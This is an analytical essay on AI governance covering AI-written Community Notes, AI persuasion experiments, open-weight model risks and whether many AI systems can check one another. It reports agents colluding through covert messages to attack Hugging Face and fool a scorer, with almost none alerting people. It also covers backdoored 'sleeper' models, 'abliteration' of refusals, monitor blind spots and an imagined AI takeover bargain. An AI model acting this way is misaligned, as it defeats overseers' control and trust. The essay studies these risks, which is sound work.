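AI can help with the shortage of note writers. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, June 2025) proposed that AI should write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer that September.

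Li and Bakker built an AI note writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same set of posts. Raters on the left, centre and right all rated the AI's notes higher on average, though the gap was smallest on the right. X nevertheless showed only 13% of the AI's notes. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to come later and collect fewer ratings. Raters were also more likely to call the AI's notes unnecessary, often because the notes corrected a joke. On posts about AI-generated content, where help might be most welcome, the AI's notes had little or no advantage over people's.

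Miller and colleagues, who work for SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes, report that X was showing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI began writing them. In June, the company's own AI wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, but its notes took up only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. No human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with a displayed note.

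Volunteers still decide which notes are shown, but an AI run by the company that operates the system writes more than half of those that appear. The company has published the AI's code and holds it to the same rules as outside AI writers, which limits the company's advantage. Volunteers can reject slanted notes, but they can't rate notes that the AI leaves unwritten.

### Betting on what will happen

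Community Notes deals mostly with claims that people can check now, and prediction markets cover claims about the future. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a minister resigns by June. If it trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. Anyone trying to make a false rumour look credible has to spend money to move the price, and better-informed people can profit by betting the other way. During the 2023 OpenAI affair, Buterin found that a market on Sam Altman's future helped people see how much each new revelation mattered.

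This correction works only if enough people are trading, and Buterin acknowledges that volume is low for all but the most prominent events. In a market on a small town's next mayor, a campaign might spend a few hundred dollars to raise its candidate's price, and nobody would gain much by correcting it. He suggests that AIs could trade in such markets, which would make correction cheap, but less reliable if all the AIs trusted the same mistaken source. Markets also don't entirely remove the need for a judge, because somebody has to decide the outcome before they can pay out.

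### Persuasion in private

Both tools work in public, where strangers can see a claim and challenge it. An AI can also persuade people one at a time in private conversations, where no volunteer can attach a note.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table compares the results with those of people who chatted about something non-political.

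| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised 7 pence more.

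The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People hardly noticed falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

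That last result matters for Community Notes because SpaceXAI trained one of its note-writing models on what people had found helpful. If raters can't spot errors, this training may reward notes that only sound right. But raters can take their time and open the sources, so they may do better than people in a fast conversation.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A short-lived effect could still influence a vote if an AI reached people in the last week of a campaign, but only if they engaged with it. The participants were paid to hold these conversations, and nobody was arguing the other side, whereas in ordinary life many people would stop reading after the second message.

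### An AI on your side

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin proposed that everyone should have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them, so that a hostile AI could not talk people out of defending themselves. It would check what they read and warn them of tricks and threats. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an analyser that is only "slightly less" superintelligent. He also wants people to get their information from more varied sources, so that no persuader can reach everybody through one channel.

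He offered "scattered pilots" as evidence rather than a trial. His example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. This scanning is useful against fraud, but it is much easier than analysing 14 minutes of well-chosen argument. An experiment like Hackenburg's would be a good test of a defensive AI, but the participants in those studies had no such assistant.

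The results suggest a simple defence in which an assistant holds back incoming messages, shortens them to human length and checks the few claims that matter most. In the experiment, limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages reduced their effect by about 4 points out of 14. Checking claims might reduce it further, though a message may also persuade people differently if they know it has been shortened.

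The assistant would probably protect its user from some kinds of manipulation by a much stronger model, but not others. Checking a date or a statistic is usually easier than building a persuasive case, so a weaker model with good sources can still catch many lies. It would do worse against an argument made entirely of true facts chosen to mislead, because it would have to know what the stronger model had left out.

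A persuader could also practise. If the assistant's weights are public, anyone can run a copy and try out drafts on it. Suppose it catches 90% of manipulative messages, and the persuader tries 20 unrelated drafts. The chance that at least one gets past is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

The figure is only illustrative, because real drafts would resemble each other. But an openly published assistant, unlike a good cipher, has no secret key to protect it from this kind of study. Buterin wants these assistants to become more personalised, which might help a little, since an attacker couldn't copy the exact version on somebody's phone.

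Running an AI at home also doesn't guarantee that it serves the user's interests. The developer can't suddenly change it, but may have already trained it with a slant that the user can't see. Someone who consults an assistant about every message gives it far more influence than any canvasser has. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power may flow to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Consulting assistants from several developers would make a slant easier to notice, unless they all share it.

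Buterin thinks it would be very hard to equip everyone in time, so he would settle at first for equipping politicians, civil servants, programmers and others who make important decisions directly. Many of the ones he knows already consult several AIs. How much partial coverage helps depends on what the persuader wants. In an election, protecting half the voters might roughly halve the effect. If the persuader needs only one official to approve a contract or hand over a password, it can keep trying officials until one ignores the warnings.

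## Whether powerful AI models should be openly released

An assistant that runs on its owner's device needs weights that the owner can download. Much of d/acc therefore depends on somebody releasing capable models openly. Supporters usually defend such releases by comparing them to open-source software, but weights differ from source code in ways that matter for safety.

### Weights are not source code

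A programmer reading OpenSSL's code could have seen that it was missing a length check, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Weights are more like a compiled program, and the nearest thing to their source code is the training data and method, which developers often keep private. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave no information about the training data when it announced the open-weight model of that name in October 2026.

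Outsiders can test a downloaded model and study its internal activity, but they may not know what to look for. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. A trigger hidden in a model's weights cannot be traced to particular files in the way Andres Freund traced the xz backdoor.

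Releasing a fix also works less well for open-weight models than for open-source software. Old copies of Log4j stayed in use for years, but the people running them were the ones at risk, so they had a reason to update. If an open-weight model helps people write malware, it endangers people other than its users. A developer who discovers this a week after release can publish a safer version, but the people most likely to misuse the model will keep the old one.

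They can also remove its safeguards. Models mostly learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and further training can undo this. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released in August. Simple tricks got round its refusals in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers also used "abliteration", which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks.

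Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already assessed GLM-5.3 separately and ranked it the strongest open-weight model in cyber skills. That supports Anthropic's claim about the model's abilities, but not its claim about the safeguards.

### What release offers

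Open weights let outside researchers do work that a closed service doesn't allow. They can examine a model's internals, retrain it to see what changes, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. If a company alters or withdraws a closed model, outside researchers can no longer check earlier findings about it.

Open models also make customers less dependent on one supplier. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model for the customers Moonshot had turned away. A hospital can also run an open model on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building and no foreign company can cut off its access.

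This independence has limits. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, compressing them to half a byte each still leaves 1.4 terabytes, far too much for a home computer. Most people who use the largest open models will therefore depend on a company with a data centre, though they can choose which one. A model that fits on a phone gives its owner more control but is much less capable.

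Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). If three companies owned every capable model, they could raise prices, refuse customers they disliked and decide which political arguments their models would make. An open model a few months behind theirs gives customers an alternative, but only as long as someone wants to pay to develop and release it. Krywko suggests that Moonshot releases its weights partly so that its model can spread beyond its own computers and compete with American companies, and Meta stopped releasing its best models when its commercial position changed.

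### From OpenAI's founding to Buterin

When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Elon Musk, one of the founders, told an interviewer that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group alone would have superhuman power. Sam Altman added that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, much as the decent majority of people contain the dangerous few.

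The founders' confidence in openness did not last long. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, emailed the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, which he thought didn't require sharing the science. Krywko reported that by July 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was arguing that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape".

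In an early analysis, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short and medium term, because more people could use and improve the technology. He worried about the period just before very advanced AI arrives. A leading developer that is two years ahead and needs six months to make its system safe can take that time and still finish first. If sharing code and methods cuts its lead to three months, a careless rival can overtake it while it does the safety work. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about safety techniques, which help every developer, but had doubts about openness in source code and capabilities.

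Removing dangerous knowledge from open models would not answer this argument, because the argument doesn't depend on criminals downloading the models. But it assumes that the leader would spend its lead on safety and could be trusted with what it then built. Buterin rejects relying on either assumption. He thinks defenders cannot cope with one actor who is far ahead, so in his reply to *AI 2027* he concluded that spreading the technology becomes important for keeping a balance of power. Whether rival AIs would restrain one another is a separate question.

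Buterin did not endorse every open release. He would "definitely not" call faster progress at the frontier good merely because it is open source, and he still thought superintelligence would be safer if it arrived in ten years rather than three. His position leaves room for a company to release open models somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. But even those releases may speed up frontier progress, because free models take customers from the leading companies and give them a reason to develop better models faster.

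### The marginal-risk test

A terrorist can learn things from a library, but few people would close libraries. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that critics of open models should likewise show what a release adds to existing dangers. They call this the *marginal risk*, and they proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Say who would misuse the model, against whom and how.
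2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. In 2024 the test gave fairly reassuring results for software attacks, because attackers already had automatic flaw-finding tools, defenders could use the same tools, and there was little evidence that open models added much risk. The results were less reassuring for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had clearly made easier to produce.

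The answer for software looks different in 2026. Without an open model, a criminal who wants to break into computers through their web browsers needs rare skills, a skilled accomplice or a closed model whose developer may refuse the request and close the account. The main existing defence is patching, which many organisations do slowly.

There is now direct evidence on the fourth step. Kumari reports that in 50 of 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' programs. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release, managed 56. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. Defenders can quickly update browsers, but they have no quick response for a power plant. The main uncertainty is how well results from isolated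 test systems carry over to real systems with people guarding them. The test also doesn't measure how much defenders gain from the same model.

Even people who specialise in open models have become less sure. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (October 2026), Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about the risks of open-weight models in cybersecurity.

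The test's result also depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. IT之家 published the scores Moonshot reported on two public tests of attack skills.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
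|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4 | 15.0 |

K3.1 Pro does not exceed the closed models' attack skills, but a criminal can't easily use a closed model's full skills because its developer screens requests. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that British and American government testers switched off the closed models' safeguards when they compared them with Kimi K3 in July. K3's own safeguards were on and did not stop it from attempting attacks. For misuse, it is fairer to compare K3.1 Pro with other open models, and it beats GLM-5.3 by 20 points on ExploitBench. Moonshot might reply that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash beat K3.1 Pro by 85.7% to 81% on Moonshot's own test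 of attack skills. Moonshot's table gives no DeepSeek score for the two public tests.

Comparing each release only with the previous one can also hide a large total increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by a tenth, each looks acceptable by itself, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with what people could do on a fixed date, such as January 2024.

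### A few months to prepare

If open models eventually reach every capability, refusing one release only delays the danger. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that this delay is useful. She called it an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. She argued that governments should use that time to strengthen defences, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly and stopping its spread would require ever more intrusive controls.

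The buffer is short, with open-weight models trailing closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. GLM-5.3 fits these figures, as it nearly matched Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome and came out about four months later. Maier reports that, according to Moonshot, K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. In November 2026 PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap had narrowed again, but it looked mainly at finance, where the lag may differ from the lag in hacking.

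Averages can also hide sudden jumps. In the government evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, but completed none of its 41 tasks. Three months later Moonshot reported a score of 74.7% for K3.1 Pro. Different people ran the tests, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable, but a defender who had planned around K3's score would have been badly unprepared.

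Four months is barely enough time to repair software. If a defender reports a flaw on the day a new closed model appears and the maintainer takes the customary 90 days to fix it, users have about a month to install the patch before an open model can find the same flaw. If the defender finds the flaw a month later, users have no time. Many maintainers take less than 90 days, but Anthropic's backlog suggests that many serious flaws take longer to fix.

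In biology, four months is much too short. It is about as long as the 100-day vaccine target, which no one has yet met, and replacing the ventilation in a country's schools would take years. A buffer of this length helps only if people have already done most of the slow work, which is a good reason to buy air filters before a dangerous model exists. People outside the company also can't use the buffer until they learn about the capability. If a developer uses a model privately for three months before announcing it, everyone else may have only one month left.

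### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous things instead of teaching it to refuse. The best-known test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study by researchers at Oxford University, the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing material that might help someone make biological weapons. They used lists of keywords to find suspicious documents, then a small AI classifier to select which to discard. This removed 8 to 9% of the data, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*.

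The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on ordinary tests of reasoning and science. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on up to 25,000 papers about subjects such as virology and bioweapons. The models resisted the attack even after 10,000 steps of training on more than 300 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. The researchers reported that filtering was over ten times more effective than the best earlier safeguards.

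This is encouraging, but the models were tiny by 2026 standards. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model may work out some of the missing facts from the remaining data. The researchers also found that a filtered model can use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt. An AI agent with a search engine could therefore look up much of what the filter removed, if it is online.

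Moonshot tried something similar with hacking skills. K3.1 Pro got steadily better at attacking software as the company trained it further, though Moonshot had not intended this. Maier reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general data and to security exercises in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Before the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the company published the weights on 5 November.

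Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering on real, recently announced flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version without the filtering succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released version on 81%. The older K3 succeeded on 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Some coverage made the filtering look far more effective. iProUP described K3 as the deliberately weakened model and quoted its much lower ExploitBench score, but K3 had not been through this filtering.

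A determined attacker could make up the difference fairly easily. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would reach 90.5% with five attempts instead of three. Some tasks are probably beyond the model however often it tries, so this overstates how easy catching up would be. But Moonshot tested the model as released, and an attacker with enough hardware could also train it on the missing material, most of which is public.

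Filtering probably worked better in biology because the dangerous knowledge there is largely specific facts, which a developer can find and delete. Attacking software is mostly skilled programming applied to a bad purpose. *Ethereum kurucusundan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that Moonshot itself says gains in general coding carry over to security tasks even without the security data. Moonshot might have to release a model that was bad at programming to remove the skill completely.

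### Restricting uses or users

Buterin welcomed Moonshot's decision because he would rather limit what a model can do than who may use it. He warned that if people mishandle this first big wave of AI risk, heavily restricted models, identity checks for every kind of interaction and intrusive surveillance could become the norm. OpenAI already requires identity checks for its strongest security models. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of technology for making malware with AI and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws, The Straits Times reported. Rules like these make people's access depend partly on where they live.

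Developers can enforce a limit on uses without checking identities or reading private conversations, and stolen credentials do not help anyone get around it. It is also almost the only kind of limit they can build into an open-weight model, because they do not know who downloads it.

The strongest objection is that in security work, whether a use is legitimate often depends on who the user is. The same code can break into a hospital's server as a test the hospital requested or as a crime. A model that doesn't distinguish between users must either help both the tester and the criminal or refuse both. Moonshot's filtering made the model somewhat worse for honest testers but still left criminals with a tool that took control of the program in four out of five test tasks.

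Limiting open models also doesn't remove the hierarchy that Buterin fears. A bank that OpenAI approves can use GPT-6 Cyber, while a volunteer in a country OpenAI doesn't serve has to rely on the weakened Kimi. Moonshot presumably still has the version that scored 90.5%. To treat everyone equally, every leading developer would have to remove the same skills from its closed models, including any it supplies to armed forces.

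Buterin's rule works better for knowledge that hardly anybody needs. Very few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus more contagious, so most users lose nothing when developers leave the answer out of a public model, and the few laboratories that do such research can get it elsewhere. In computer security, millions of people have a legitimate use for the dangerous skill, and developers who removed enough of it to stop criminals would also take it away from legitimate users.

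## Whether many AI systems can hold one another in check

Supporters of open release often hope it will keep any one AI, or its owner, from dominating everyone else. If many companies and countries had AI of similar strength, the others could join together to stop one that turned aggressive. In 2023 Buterin called this idea "polytheistic AI" and described it as the main approach favoured by people who oppose putting a single world body in charge. He doubted that such a balance would last.

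His doubts came partly from Ethereum. People who help run the network deposit money, known as a stake, and their computers vote on which transactions are valid. These people can choose between several independently written programs, called clients. Transactions become final once computers with two-thirds of the stake have approved them. If computers with more than two-thirds of the stake run the same client, and a fault makes it approve something invalid, the mistake may become final. If a client run by computers with more than a third of the stake stops working, nothing becomes final until enough of those computers recover.

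The client Prysm once had more than 70% of the network. By November 2023 its share was below 45%, too low for Prysm alone to finalize a mistake but still high enough for a fault in it to halt finalization. Buterin stressed that Ethereum's community had deliberately pushed for variety and that the market had not produced the change by itself. The community used social pressure where a country would use competition law, and Buterin claimed only partial success.

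Balance would probably be harder to maintain among AI systems than among Ethereum clients. Ethereum users lose little by switching clients, because all the clients follow the same rules, but a company that switches from the best AI to a weaker one loses customers to rivals that keep the best one. Buterin also noted that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies, in which one big supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several small ones. AI may be such a market, since doubling a developer's customers halves the cost per customer of training a model.

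Buterin was most worried about AI that improves itself. Suppose two developers follow the same path, but one is three months ahead. The first doubling in capability takes twelve months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, because better AI speeds up the research. The leader's AI is about 19% more capable at first and four times as capable twenty months later, although the lead is still three months. If every doubling took twelve months, the gap would stay at 19%. Shortages of chips or slow experiments might prevent the speed-up, but he thought that once AIs were more powerful than people, nobody could restore a lost balance of power.

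### What a balance requires

Suppose five AI systems have strengths of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10. If attack and defence are equally effective, the strongest cannot beat the other four, because together they have 70. But if attack is three times as effective as defence, its 30 counts as 90 and it wins. It also wins if the systems with 25 and 10 join it, since it then has 65 against 35. Having several systems of similar strength therefore protects people only if attack has no great advantage over defence and enough of the other systems resist.

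Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. The first measure would do more to preserve a balance of power, because a company that only rents access to somebody else's model can be cut off during a dispute.

The weaker parties may also fail to act together, even when their combined strength would be enough. In ancient China, several states formed alliances against the growing power of Qin, but the alliances kept falling apart, and between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another. Each rival had reason to leave the fighting to the others or make a separate peace with Qin. The owners of AI systems would have similar reasons, and so might the systems themselves if they pursued goals of their own.

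The systems must also fail independently. Suppose ten AI monitors watch for sabotage, and each misses 20% of attempts. If their mistakes are unrelated, all ten miss about one attempt in ten million. If they are copies of one model and make identical mistakes, they all miss the same 20%. If the models are different but 5% of attempts exploit a weakness they all share, at least 5% get through no matter how many monitors there are.

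Different designs reduce this problem without removing it. In May 2023 an unusual load on the network overwhelmed two separately written Ethereum clients, Prysm and Teku, and transactions twice stopped becoming final, the second time for more than an hour. AI models seem to share weaknesses too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were ordinary test questions, so the overlap might be smaller or larger for sabotage, but buying monitors from several companies does not make them independent.

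### Preventing collusion

Even AI monitors that could catch each other may instead work together against the people they serve. People usually call this collusion. The post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that collusion differs from other cooperation only in that people object to it. A developer who trains agents to divide up a large programming job also teaches them skills they could use to cheat together.

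Economists have studied the same problem among companies that fix prices. Suppose n sellers keep their price high and share a profit of 1 each month. A seller who undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once, and the price war that follows leaves nobody with any profit. If a pound next month is worth δ pounds today, sticking to the agreement pays when

(1/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers can collude if a pound next month is worth at least 50p to them today. Ten sellers need it to be worth at least 90p. If sellers will meet only once, they have no future profits to lose, so undercutting always pays. Earlier research found that pricing agents built on similar language models can collude in this way, but Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that such collusion is fragile.

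Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can make collusion fail even among superintelligent systems. He makes the argument in a report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), and again in AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He argues that people can divide a large task among AIs that have no reason to unite, so humanity need not face them as a single group. In his scheme, several AIs compete to propose plans, and others look for faults in them. People choose a plan with advice from competing AIs. Specialised agents then each carry out a small part of it, while other systems check budgets, deadlines and compliance with the law.

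In this arrangement the systems have different training, information and goals, and they can communicate only through a few channels that people have chosen. Designers can also use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier tasks, so one system cannot reward another later for staying quiet. Any single critic can expose a bad plan, so a conspiracy has to include every critic. Drexler adds that people would want most of these features anyway, because varied proposals and independent critics produce better answers.

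Critics reply that several systems much cleverer than people would find a way to cooperate if it served them all, perhaps by predicting each other's choices without communicating. Even systems with different goals could agree to take control from people and divide what they gained.

An invented example shows when that deal would be attractive. Suppose twenty AIs with different goals have a 50% chance of seizing the world's resources and would share them equally. Each can expect 2.5% of the total. People could get one to inform on the others by offering it 3%, which is a huge share to give up but far better than losing everything. The informer would have to trust people to keep their promise, and they would have to remain powerful enough to do so. Now suppose the twenty are copies with a single goal. That goal is served equally well whichever copy controls the resources, so each copy values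 the plot at 50% of the total and would refuse 3%. Drexler's argument is therefore much stronger for varied systems than for copies, but developers have a commercial reason to run copies, because running another copy of the best model costs far less than training a different one.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence about copies comes from OpenAI's tests in July 2026. The company ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, on a test of hacking skill. The task was impossible by the permitted method for perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs in the test. Some agents found a way to leave messages that others could read, and began working together to cheat.

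METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. OpenAI let investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study the records for six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. According to METR, they could have scored perfectly with answers they had worked out within hours of making contact.

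The agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's work, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some risked their own scores to get information for the rest. Others told one reluctant agent that it had little to lose and that its sacrifice could save hundreds.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back because of it. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. A more typical agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried. The attack faded after many agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face then locked out the remaining agents.

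The table compares the incident with the conditions in Drexler's argument.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | The OpenAI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | About 1,200 |
| A plan that works without everybody | A plan that any one refusal stops | Refusals made little difference |
| Similar systems | Varied systems | About 95% were one model |
| Free communication | Limited communication | Isolated in theory, but not in practice |
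| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others cannot see | Several days of shared messages |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Extensive shared notes |

Having many agents gave no protection when nearly everything else favoured collusion. Limiting communication helps only if the limits hold, and agents that are good at hacking may get round them. However, OpenAI had not given any of these agents the job of guarding the others. According to the Turkish news report *Buterin'den yapay zeka güvenliği için kripto önerisi*, Drexler pointed out that the agents that objected could not stop the test or alert a responsible person. He also cited a monitoring system, added later, that cut the unwanted behaviour more than a hundredfold.

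We can infer very little from the incident about how rival systems would behave. Nearly all of the remaining 5% of agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, also an OpenAI model. All the agents had the same kind of task and the same reason to cheat, and OpenAI had trained at least some of them to collaborate. Agents from Anthropic or Moonshot might have refused or reported the attack, or they might have joined, since an impossible test would have given them the same motive. Even for OpenAI's models, 700 out of 1,200 doesn't measure the share of all agents that would join an attack, because most of the tens of thousands of agents apparently never found the messages.

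METR's investigation gave a further reason to avoid using AI models to check their close relatives. Its staff had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but an auditor that adopts an agent's viewpoint can miss misconduct without intending to deceive.

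The agents mostly pursued high scores, and METR rarely found them trying to hide from people. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that the incident followed nearly the same course as an AI takeover would. According to the summary of his lectures that he and Wiblin published, the main things missing were an ambition to take full control and a view of humans as obstacles.

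### Borrowing from blockchains

In a reply to Drexler's essay about the incident on 14 September 2026, Buterin suggested that AI designers borrow methods that blockchain communities use against collusion. According to the Turkish report, he saw the two fields as mirror images. On a blockchain, fixed rules govern people, while in AI safety, people and weaker models try to govern stronger ones. In both, the participants may collude to defeat the controls over them.

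He drew on his 2020 essay about harmful coordination, such as vote-buying or large Bitcoin miners colluding to attack the network. His remedies included secret ballots, rewards for informers, decentralisation, and rules that make people who support a decision bear some of its consequences.

A secret ballot makes vote-buying harder because the buyer cannot tell whether the voter kept the bargain. Designers could similarly hide each AI monitor's report from every other system, so that an agent could not tell which monitors had kept quiet. This should work fairly well among different models but less well among copies, since each copy could guess what the others had reported by considering what it would report itself.

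Making supporters pay is harder to copy with AI systems. Ethereum deters participants from breaking certain rules by taking part of their deposit if they do. An AI has no deposit unless somebody gives it one, and it may not care about losing it. A developer could instead train a monitor to avoid approving plans that later turn out badly, but this works only for harm that people discover and survive. As a last resort, blockchain users can abandon a captured network and continue on a copy of it, but people could not do that if AI controlled their power stations and armies.

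Buterin proposed a principle, not a product or standard, and nobody has shown how well it would work in a real system. A useful first trial would recreate the July conditions in a sealed environment, with monitors from several developers and a reward for reporting, and measure how often a monitor raised the alarm.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if all this works, and no AI seizes power or conspires with another, people could still lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do nearly everything people do, these institutions have less reason to listen to them. People might keep the right to vote, but it would be harder to enforce against a government that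 no longer needed their work, taxes or obedience.

The losses can reinforce each other. Companies that depend on AI get richer and lobby for laws that suit them, while AI-written news and entertainment make the change seem normal. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it. Suppose people run half of an economy's companies, measured by size, and AI runs the other half. If the companies run by people grow by 3% a year and those run by AI grow by 8%, the companies run by people will make up only 19% of the total after 30 years, without anyone breaking a law or taking anything by force.

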